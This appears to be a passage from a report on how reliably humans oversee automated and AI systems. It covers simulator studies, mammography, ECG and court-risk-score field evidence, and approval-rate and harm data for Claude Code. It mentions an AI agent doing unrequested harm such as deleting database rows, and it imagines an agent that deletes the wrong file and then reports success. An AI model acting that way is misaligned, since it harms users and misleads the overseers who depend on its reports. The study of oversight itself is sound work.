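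Only two of the 28 replications in that survey used effect sizes to compare their results with the earlier work. For an overseer, the size of an effect matters more than whether it is statistically significant. A warning that raises the hit rate by 20 points may justify deploying a system, but a 2-point increase probably doesn't, and a replication reported only as "confirmed" could have found either.

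Researchers can also produce significant results by choosing what to report. An oversight experiment might measure accuracy, hit rate, false-alarm rate, speed and trust. *Crisis Ahead?* shows that if nothing has any effect and a researcher runs five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. A preregistered plan lets readers see which of the five tests was meant to be the main one. Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, looked for preregistration, an explanation of the sample size, and shared data, code or materials. Most articles mentioned none of these. Readers therefore usually can't rule out selective reporting, though the omissions aren't evidence of misconduct.

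### What a p-curve can add

Researchers use a p-curve to look for selective reporting from the published results alone. It includes only significant p-values (those below 0.05). If there is no real effect and no selective analysis, these should be spread evenly, with one in five below 0.01. If there is a real effect, they cluster near zero, and with 80% power about three-quarters would be below 0.01. Many values just under 0.05 suggest that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance.

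Researchers have applied p-curve analysis to single findings and to whole subfields. In *P-curving the Evidence*, Moussaoui, Hyk and colleagues (2024) applied it to the p-values in *Human Factors* from 2017 to 2023. But Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using p-curve tests at all. They show that adding stronger evidence can make the result weaker, and that a single p-value very close to 0.05 can outweigh many strong ones. Of the published p-curves they reviewed, 84% reported "evidential value".

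In his reply, *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025), one of the method's inventors, largely accepts that these flaws exist but argues that they rarely matter. In his simulations, making every result slightly stronger weakened the p-curve in at most 2.8% of cases. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes when a user drops the most extreme values.

They also disagree about using p-curves to estimate average power, which should predict how many studies would succeed if repeated. According to Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), which promotes a competing method, the p-curve for a large psychology project implied that 91% of replications would succeed, but only 36% did. The site attributes the gap to wide variation in power between studies. Simonsohn attributes it to a few studies with extremely high power, and reports simulations in which p-curve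 performed well despite variation in power.

For a regulator, the more important limitation is that even when the method works, a favourable p-curve could result from just one real effect. Morey and Davis-Stober explain that this is because the test for evidential value rejects only the idea that every effect in the set is zero. If a company submits 20 studies of oversight and the p-curve is favourable, the study of the company's own arrangement could still be a false positive. A favourable p-curve also doesn't provide a hit rate.

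### Which findings to rely on

The best-supported finding is that people decide better with AI advice than without it, but when the AI is better than they are, they usually do worse with its advice than the AI does alone. Dozens of experiments with different tasks support this, and newer ones fit the pattern. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, physicians and students were less accurate than a 90% reliable AI. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants would have done better by accepting all the model's answers. The size of the gain over people alone is less certain because of the signs of publication bias.

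Conceptual replications also support the claim that wrong advice leads people to make mistakes. The effect appeared among radiologists reading mammograms, participants judging defendants and professionals choosing between applicants. A regulator can therefore assume that automation bias is a risk in most oversight arrangements, although its strength varies greatly between them.

Other results need repeating before anyone relies on them. The apparent benefit of combining explanations with feedback comes from at most ten studies, none of which tested it directly. Anthropic's 13.6% hit rate and Yan's finding that written rules gave weaker protection each come from one experiment. Both experiments had more participants than most of the studies in this section, so chance is a smaller concern than whether the results would hold with another set of commands or another simulated day.

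Effect inflation is well documented for the graph-reading experiment and likely for the gain over people alone. For most proposals to improve oversight, it is only suspected, because nobody has compared a small study with a much larger repeat. Such repeats would be expensive because they need many participants. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested on 12 people had an effect size of 0.18 for accuracy. If that is its true size, a study comparing two separate groups would need about 480 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

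## Whether simulator results carry over to real work

Even a large, successful replication may not predict what happens at work if both it and the original experiment took place in a simulator. Simulators are useful for testing oversight because failures in them harm nobody and the tester knows exactly when each one began. Researchers say a simulator has absolute validity for a measurement if its result is the same size as in real work, and relative validity if only the direction or ranking is the same.

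Suppose drivers on a real street average 50 km/h, and slow to 42 when the council narrows the lanes. In a simulator of the same street, they slow from 62 to 50. The simulator has relative validity, so the council could use it to test whether narrower lanes slow traffic. But to estimate how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, the council needs the drivers' real speed, and the speeds in the simulator are too high.

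A simulator can show which of two designs works better for an overseer and still overstate how many harmful actions the overseer will catch at work. Suppose overseers in a simulator catch 80% of harmful actions with one screen layout and 70% with another, but only 55% and 45% at work. The company would choose the better layout based on the simulator results. But if it also used those results to claim a limit on the remaining harm, it would expect 20 of every 100 harmful actions to get past the overseer, when 45 would.

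Relative validity isn't always enough to choose between designs either. If the better layout costs more, the company needs to know whether it gains ten points or one. If an automatic check catches 65% of harmful actions in both settings, the human overseer catches more than the check in the simulator but less at work. A simulator can change how people behave without changing how software behaves, so one that ranks two layouts correctly may still wrongly rank a person above a program.

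### Simulators compared with real roads

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving on a road, using measures such as average speed, lane position and number of driving errors. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and neither in a third.

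At most half of the studies achieved absolute validity, because only half achieved either kind. Some of those may have succeeded only because they were too small to detect a difference between simulator and road. There is no comparable figure for AI oversight, since none of the experiments described so far compared its results with live work.

Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between how realistic a simulator is and how accurate its results are. One possible reason is that a crash in a simulator can't hurt anyone, however lifelike the graphics. A developer therefore can't establish that its test environment is valid just by listing its realistic features.

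### More automation in the nuclear control room

A dispute about nuclear power plants concerns whether laboratory findings apply to professionals. It began with a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a system does more of the work, especially the later steps. A medical system, for example, might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver it.

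The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means the outcome tended to rise with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

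In a meta-analysis of experiments, more automation seemed to help while it worked and make things worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its correlations don't show how much worse, since few of the original papers reported effect sizes and the meta-analysis could only rank the conditions within each experiment.

Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that spanned this change, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six had measured that performance, so the figure is weak support for a design rule. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts.

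In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether data like these could support design decisions for complex work. Their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), reported a test with professionals. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant's behaviour. A computerised procedure system helped them test the plant's pressure relief valves, and every crew worked at four degrees of automation, starting with none.

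In each scenario, one relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the operators had to close a separate block valve. Later a disturbance and then a reactor shutdown made the stuck valve dangerous again. The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well the crews handled the failure or on their workload. Their measured awareness of the situation was higher with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

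### Objections to the control-room experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, for example by suggesting a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve failed while the procedure system still worked. A system that helps people manage faults could easily improve their response to a broken valve, but this would be little evidence of how they respond when the system misleads them.

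They also objected to the awareness measure, a questionnaire that asked operators how important various plant readings were. Operators can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not test whether better performance in normal conditions came with worse performance during failures. And the operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which does fit the lumberjack effect.

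The small number of crews was another weakness. With eight crews, a comparison of two degrees of automation has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large effect. The small number of crews also weakens the result that favoured Jamieson and Skraaning. The statistics in their presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, imply that the awareness analysis treated about 22 operators as separate cases. These operators worked in crews, so the result probably looks more precise than it is.

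Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), this time with a reported power of 94%. This partly answers the objection about sample size. But if the same crews ran the extra scenarios, we learn more about those crews than about others. Adding scenarios in which the plant fails also doesn't show what happens when the procedure system fails.

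Other experiments give each side some support. In an earlier test of automated procedures, also described by Jamieson and Skraaning, people worked more efficiently with more automation and had no significant loss when something failed. This matches the benefit predicted by the lumberjack effect but not the predicted loss. Judging by its statistics, the test had only about six participants, most of them engineers, so it could have missed a serious loss. The presentation also lists four experiments by other teams with professional or military participants, and none of the recorded results for failures show a significant loss. One of these experiments also had six participants, and another had three per condition.

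Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has shown the trade-off convincingly in a realistic control room, so designers should not assume that every increase in automation will make crews worse at handling failures. But their experiment had few crews and did not test misleading automation, so it doesn't show that professionals are immune. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex real work.

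Newer results don't fit a single rule either. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, a 2025 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared two arrangements in a simulated control room. In management by consent, the automation waits for the operator's approval, and in management by exception, it continues unless the operator steps in. These resemble the approver and monitor roles in AI oversight. Management by exception made people faster on some tasks, but in some scenarios it also increased time pressure and workload, particularly on simpler tasks. By contrast, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted phases of a complex control task. A company that moves its overseers from approving to monitoring therefore can't assume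 their job will become easier.

### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the disputed valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions of failure can be too narrow or too broad to be useful, and use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. Their own list of failures includes a loss of power to an automatic system, as well as automation that works as designed in conditions its designers never planned for and modes of operation that operators can't see.

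The article drew fifteen commentaries. One critic accepted most of the objections to the control-room experiment but agreed with the experimenters that the stuck valve was a realistic kind of automation failure. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a complementary classification. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure as researchers include more of the surrounding organisation in the system, and argued for allowing several definitions.

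The definition of failure affects which experiments count as evidence. The valve experiment is a fair test if a failure is anything that stops the automation from doing its job, but not if the automation itself has to malfunction. Researchers can avoid some of the argument by stating exactly what went wrong and what the operator could see.

By that standard, both sides' evidence is less relevant to AI oversight than it first appears. In the valve experiment, the procedure stopped. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the figure for performance after a failure came from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file and then reports success gives the overseer no such sign of failure. Laboratory research may cover these cases poorly. For one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in studies of automated driving and found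 only two studies with systemic failures, the group that includes automation working as intended outside the conditions it was built for.

### Students in place of operators

Professional operators are scarce and expensive, so the NRC also tested whether students could take their place. For *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (2023), Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues trained university students to act as reactor operators with simplified controls. The students checked instruments, watched for changes and operated controls. The researchers left out tasks that depended on an operator's knowledge of the plant, which the students lacked.

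*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 former operators on the same type of touchscreen simulator. About 60% of each group rated their overall workload as low, and the groups did not differ significantly on the main workload scale or the physiological measures. The researchers concluded that trained novices can serve as models of experts.

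The results do not fully support this conclusion. With groups of 71 and 18, the 95% interval around a standardised difference extends about half a standard deviation either way, so the groups could still differ substantially. On a second questionnaire, the former operators reported significantly lower demands on some scales, including two that concerned spatial thinking. The researchers had also simplified the students' task to make it feel about as demanding as the full task does to an expert. Similar workload shows that this adjustment worked reasonably well, but people who find a task equally demanding can still notice different errors.

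*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared two simulators, using 48 former operators in 24 crews. Nine crews used the touchscreen simulator and fifteen used a full-size one with physical controls. The participants match the former operators in Lin and colleagues' paper in number and age, so the two publications are probably not independent.

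Workload patterns were broadly similar in the two simulators but not identical; for example, heart rate rose most during the monitoring tasks on the touchscreen simulator but not on the full-size one. The researchers concluded that results from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to control rooms with physical controls. They could not easily measure how well operators performed on the full-size simulator, so they scored communication between crew members instead. The study supports using a cheaper simulator to study workload, but it provides no evidence that results from either simulator would predict how many faults operators catch in a plant.

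In studies of AI oversight, students may be adequate substitutes for real overseers when the task is to follow a simple written rule, such as rejecting any payment above a limit, but they are much less suitable when the task is to spot errors in a plausible medical report or piece of code.

### Displays that help with one kind of automation

A design can also fail to carry over when the automation changes, even if the overseers stay the same. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that made automation more transparent by showing what it was doing and why. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators.

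In the first two experiments, operators benefited from displays that made the plant's automatic devices more transparent. These devices, such as controllers and safety interlocks, control individual parts of the plant. In the third, operators showed no such benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, much like an AI agent that reports its progress.

The third experiment changed both the automation and the displays, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit. Transparency may still help with other agent-like systems. In one experiment, 34 ship navigators understood an autonomous collision-avoidance system better when it showed more information, but they took longer to understand its decisions when it also displayed its reasoning. Developers of AI agents should therefore test their own displays and measure both whether overseers understand the agent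 better and whether they catch more errors.

### Carrying a result over to real work

A company that uses a simulator to estimate how much harm oversight will fail to prevent should test the people who will do the job, or others with the same training and experience. The simulation should include the kinds of error the company's AI system makes. A crew's response to a stuck valve is poor evidence of how it would respond to wrong advice, and an overseer who quickly notices a crashed agent may miss a false statement in a finished report.

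Errors in the test should be about as rare as they are at work. In the control-room experiment, a valve stuck in all four scenarios, and the critic mentioned above argued that crews would have expected a fault after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution. That suggests the task had not become too easy, but it doesn't show how the crews would have responded to an unexpected fault.

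Session length matters too. A ten-minute test could not have detected the lower hit rate that Anthropic found among testers who had already answered many prompts.

Realistic sessions with rare errors can be affordable. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. The company could give each of 60 overseers 1,000 actions, with one harmful action at a random point. At ten seconds per action, each session would last just under three hours, and the company would get 60 trials, each on a different person. If only one action in a million is harmful, this approach is impractical. The company could instead test several higher rates and see whether overseers catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, but it would have to assume that the trend continues down to the real rate.

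Meeting these conditions makes a simulator more realistic, but the driving review suggests that realism doesn't guarantee validity, so the company also needs at least one comparison with real work. Suppose the 60 overseers catch 48 errors in the simulator, and another 60 catch only 33 similar errors at work. The hit rate falls from 80% to 55%, and the 95% interval for the drop is about 9 to 41 points. This shows that the simulator overstates performance, but the interval is too wide to give a precise correction. If the company later changes the task or the AI system, the gap may change too.

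To find out whether the simulator ranks two screen layouts correctly, the company has to test both layouts in the simulator and in real work, which takes far more data. With 60 people in each of the four groups and one error per person, the estimated change in one layout's advantage between the simulator and real work would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

A company that only wants to choose between two layouts can tolerate some artificiality in the simulator if it affects both equally, but often it won't. For example, highlighting suspicious actions may help little in a simulator where people expect an error every few minutes, but help a great deal at work, where they might see one a month. Realistic errors at a realistic rate therefore matter even when the company only needs to rank the layouts.

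## Trials and observational studies in clinics and courts

Hospitals and courts have used computer advice for decades, so researchers can study how people handle it in real work, where errors occur at their natural rate and can harm someone. In a field trial, researchers assign people or cases to different arrangements. In an observational study, they compare arrangements that hospitals or courts chose for themselves, so the groups may have differed from the start.

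### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved it in 1998, and much of the early evidence came from mammograms that researchers had selected. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, examined 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancer a later screening found. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these should have led to further tests, and CAD marked the cancer in 89 of the 115 (77%). The paper concluded that CAD could potentially have cut missed cancers by 77%, but a reduction that large would require radiologists to act on all 89 marks.

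*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested that step in a reader study with 19 radiologists and 120 cases, 31 of them with cancer. CAD raised the radiologists' hit rate from 32% to 42% and their false-alarm rate from 17% to 24%. (A hit here means finding a cancer, not catching a computer error.) By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity d′ barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51. With CAD, the radiologists were more willing to order further tests but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

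The same thing happened in ordinary practice. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a release from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes Joshua Fenton and colleagues' study of 222,135 women at 43 facilities. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD during the study, the hit rate rose from 80% to 84%, which was not statistically significant, and the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 13%. Again, d′ hardly changed (2.15 before and 2.13 after). Biopsies rose by 20%, and the researchers estimated that 156 women had a false recall for every additional cancer CAD helped find.

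By 2008, radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD) for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The hit rate was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and the false-alarm rates were almost identical. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the hit rate was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This could be automation bias, but these radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others, so differences between sites may have contributed. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

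The lower prevalence of cancer in practice helps explain why the early promise faded. About a quarter of the cases in the reader study had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in Lehman and colleagues' data. In the reader study, the software made roughly 20 marks for every cancer it marked. In practice, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each cancer marked, according to NIH, and someone who has dismissed that many can easily dismiss a correct one.

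A randomised trial in England gave a more favourable result, but it compared CAD with a second radiologist. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one radiologist with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two radiologists without it found 199. This supports using CAD to save a second radiologist's time, although recalls were slightly more frequent with CAD (3.9% against 3.4%). The trial had no group with one unaided radiologist, so we can't tell from it how much CAD contributed.

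### The Swedish screening trial

Modern AI has done better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

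Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces them. The upper limit is just within the preset non-inferiority margin of 20% more.

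The two hit rates are hard to compare because they leave out cancers that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the group without AI probably had dozens of similar cancers that remained undetected, so 73.8% overstates the share of existing cancers that the unaided radiologists found. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, but some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

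The trial is good evidence for replacing two unaided radiologists with this arrangement, but it does not show how often radiologists catch the AI's errors. It had no AI-only group, and its overall hit rate combines cancers the AI flagged with cancers the AI scored low but a radiologist found. To measure oversight, researchers would have to count how many of the low-scored cancers the single radiologist caught.

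Those cancers matter because a low score also means that no second radiologist reads the scan. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, the version of Transpara used in Sweden gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to only one radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 94% of cancers found at screening but was no better on interval cancers.

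*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A wrong AI score therefore could not influence the first two readings, but this arrangement doesn't save the radiologists' time.

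### Wrong computer readings of heart traces

Studies of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, come closer to measuring oversight because they start with the computer's mistakes. Many ECG machines suggest a diagnosis, which a physician is supposed to check. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) collected 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke.

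The researchers reread the ECGs and found that the computer had been wrong for 382 patients. The physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the error for 92 of them, or 24%. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to prevent blood clots. The physicians' hit rate, the share of errors they corrected, was 76%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 80%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some physicians may have treated several of these patients.

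Physicians in Swedish primary care did worse. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reports 89 wrong computer readings among 988 patients. Records contained a physician's interpretation for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of these (47%) the physician had accepted the error. Twelve patients started unnecessary treatment to prevent clots.

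Lindow and colleagues also cite a hospital study in which physicians corrected 85% of such errors. The computer was wrong about 9% of the time in both settings, so rarity alone can't explain the gap. Expertise probably explains part of it. In nine of the Swedish cases, the physician asked a cardiologist, and all nine patients got the right diagnosis.

These studies give no false-alarm rate, because they did not count how often physicians rejected correct readings. They also left out patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed. Physicians may find those errors harder to catch, because nothing on the printout draws attention to them.

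### Judges who can overrule a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple algorithm that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

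*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of such a score in real courtrooms. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. In the first year's 1,891 cases, judges released 705 of 943 people on a signature when they were not given the score, and 705 of 948 when they were.

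*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24% when the judge had. When they saw it, judges overruled 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail, but only 70 of 613 for release. Showing judges the score did not significantly change their accuracy.

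Following the score automatically would have been worse, at least for predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well without bail. The judges' freedom to depart from the recommendation was therefore useful, even though the recommendation did not measurably help them.

### Overrides with missing outcomes

If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, researchers can see whether that person commits a new crime, but when the judge overrules a recommendation for release and requires bail, they can't see what the person would have done without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they observe.

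Suppose 120 of the 162 people whom judges released against the recommendation behaved well, so those 120 overrides were correct. The 70 overrides in the other direction could all have been correct or all wrong, so the share of correct overrides could be anywhere between 52% and 82%. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. A judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who commits a new crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have. Let q be the share of all arrested people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature. The second kind of mistake equals q minus the share whom the judge released and who committed no crime. Since q should be about the same in both groups, it cancels out:

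difference in mistakes = difference in (released, new crime) − difference in (released, no new crime)

Imai and colleagues' data provide both terms.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail, outcome without bail unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Judges' error rate was a little under 2 percentage points lower with the score than without it. Without further statistical adjustment, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, so this is no evidence of a real improvement. The calculation assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. It gives the difference between the two error rates, but not the rates themselves.

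*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. The court in a large mid-Atlantic city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges should have seen similar defendants. Defendants released by lenient judges therefore help show what those detained by strict judges would have done if released.

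The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

These estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones. Without that extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be from 0% to 98%. Similarly, when judges see information that the algorithm doesn't, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the missing outcomes.

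The two court studies seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether judges improve on an algorithm, but they made different comparisons. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as issued, which were stricter than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues first adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. An algorithm can be better than a judge at ranking people by risk and still produce worse decisions because its threshold is too low. In that case, a court might gain more from raising the threshold than from relying on judges to correct the results.

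Researchers can detect some problems with overrides without the missing outcomes. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, by contrast, judges departed from a risk tool in ways that spared young people some of the longer sentences it would have produced.

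### Where field and laboratory results differ

Wrong computer output misleads people in laboratory tests as well as in clinics. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which trainee doctors read 57% of a set of ECGs correctly without the computer, but 48% when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Patient Care reported a reader study that included cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD) had left unmarked. Radiologists found 37% of those cancers without CAD and 30% with it.

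In another experiment that Lindow and colleagues cite, physicians interpreted ECGs from simulated cases. Only 24% corrected one wrong rhythm reading and 10% corrected the other, compared with correction rates of 53% to 85% in real clinics. The two test ECGs may have been unusually hard, and physicians at work can examine the patient or ask a colleague. The rate at which people catch errors in a laboratory can therefore be too low as well as too high, so a company can't treat it as a cautious estimate.

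Laboratory tests can also make people look worse compared with AI. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but roughly matched their performance in actual screening. Radiologists may be less careful when no patient depends on the answer. A regulator who relied on the reader studies could wrongly conclude that the radiologist adds nothing.

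Testing on real past cases avoids that problem but can't replace a live test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the AI's threshold needed to be reset because the new cases differed too much from the earlier ones.

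Even in real work, the result can depend on when researchers measure it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A court that measured overrides only in the weeks before an election would have mistaken this temporary caution for the judges' usual behaviour.

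## Approval records and planted errors in live work

A field trial covers a fixed period, but an AI system can change within weeks, so an organisation also needs evidence it can keep collecting. Most organisations already log what their overseers approve and reject. Airports also plant fictional threats in the luggage their security staff inspect.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, but someone can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans.

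Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and one in 1,000 is harmful. One overseer catches every harmful action and another misses them all.

| | Catches everything | Misses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 290 of 9,990 | 300 of 9,990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

With p for the prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

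rejection rate = pH + (1 − p)F

If 0.1% of actions are harmful, the rejection rate is only about 0.1 percentage points higher when users catch all of them than when they catch none. Nearly all of the fall in rejections from 7% to 3% would then have to come from users rejecting fewer harmless actions. They may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have started proposing more sensible commands.

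A rejection rate can expose poor oversight when errors are common. If an audit finds that 10% of outputs are wrong and the overseer rejects only 3%, the overseer is catching at most 30% of the errors. But a high rejection rate doesn't establish good oversight, because the overseer may be rejecting correct outputs.

An approval rate also leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

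In its guidance *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to record the reasons for each override. This helps a little because an expert can then check whether each objection was right, but the missed errors are among the approvals. In the example, the careless overseer's 9,700 approvals include 10 harmful actions. An expert who rechecked 300 of those approvals at random would have a 73% chance of finding none of the 10.

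### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often the agent did harm with and without human approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The agent did unrequested harm at that level or above in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier did the checking.

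These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and serious harm occurred in six sessions per mode. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode could have more harmless sessions flagged if, for example, the safety systems also flagged attempts that the classifier had blocked. If manual mode had more harmless sessions flagged instead, auto mode would be even safer than the percentages suggest.

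Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose their own mode. Developers working on live databases may have preferred to approve commands themselves, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. Some harmful actions in that group may also have run under a user's broad permission rule, so nobody had a chance to reject them. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, which could explain part of its advantage.

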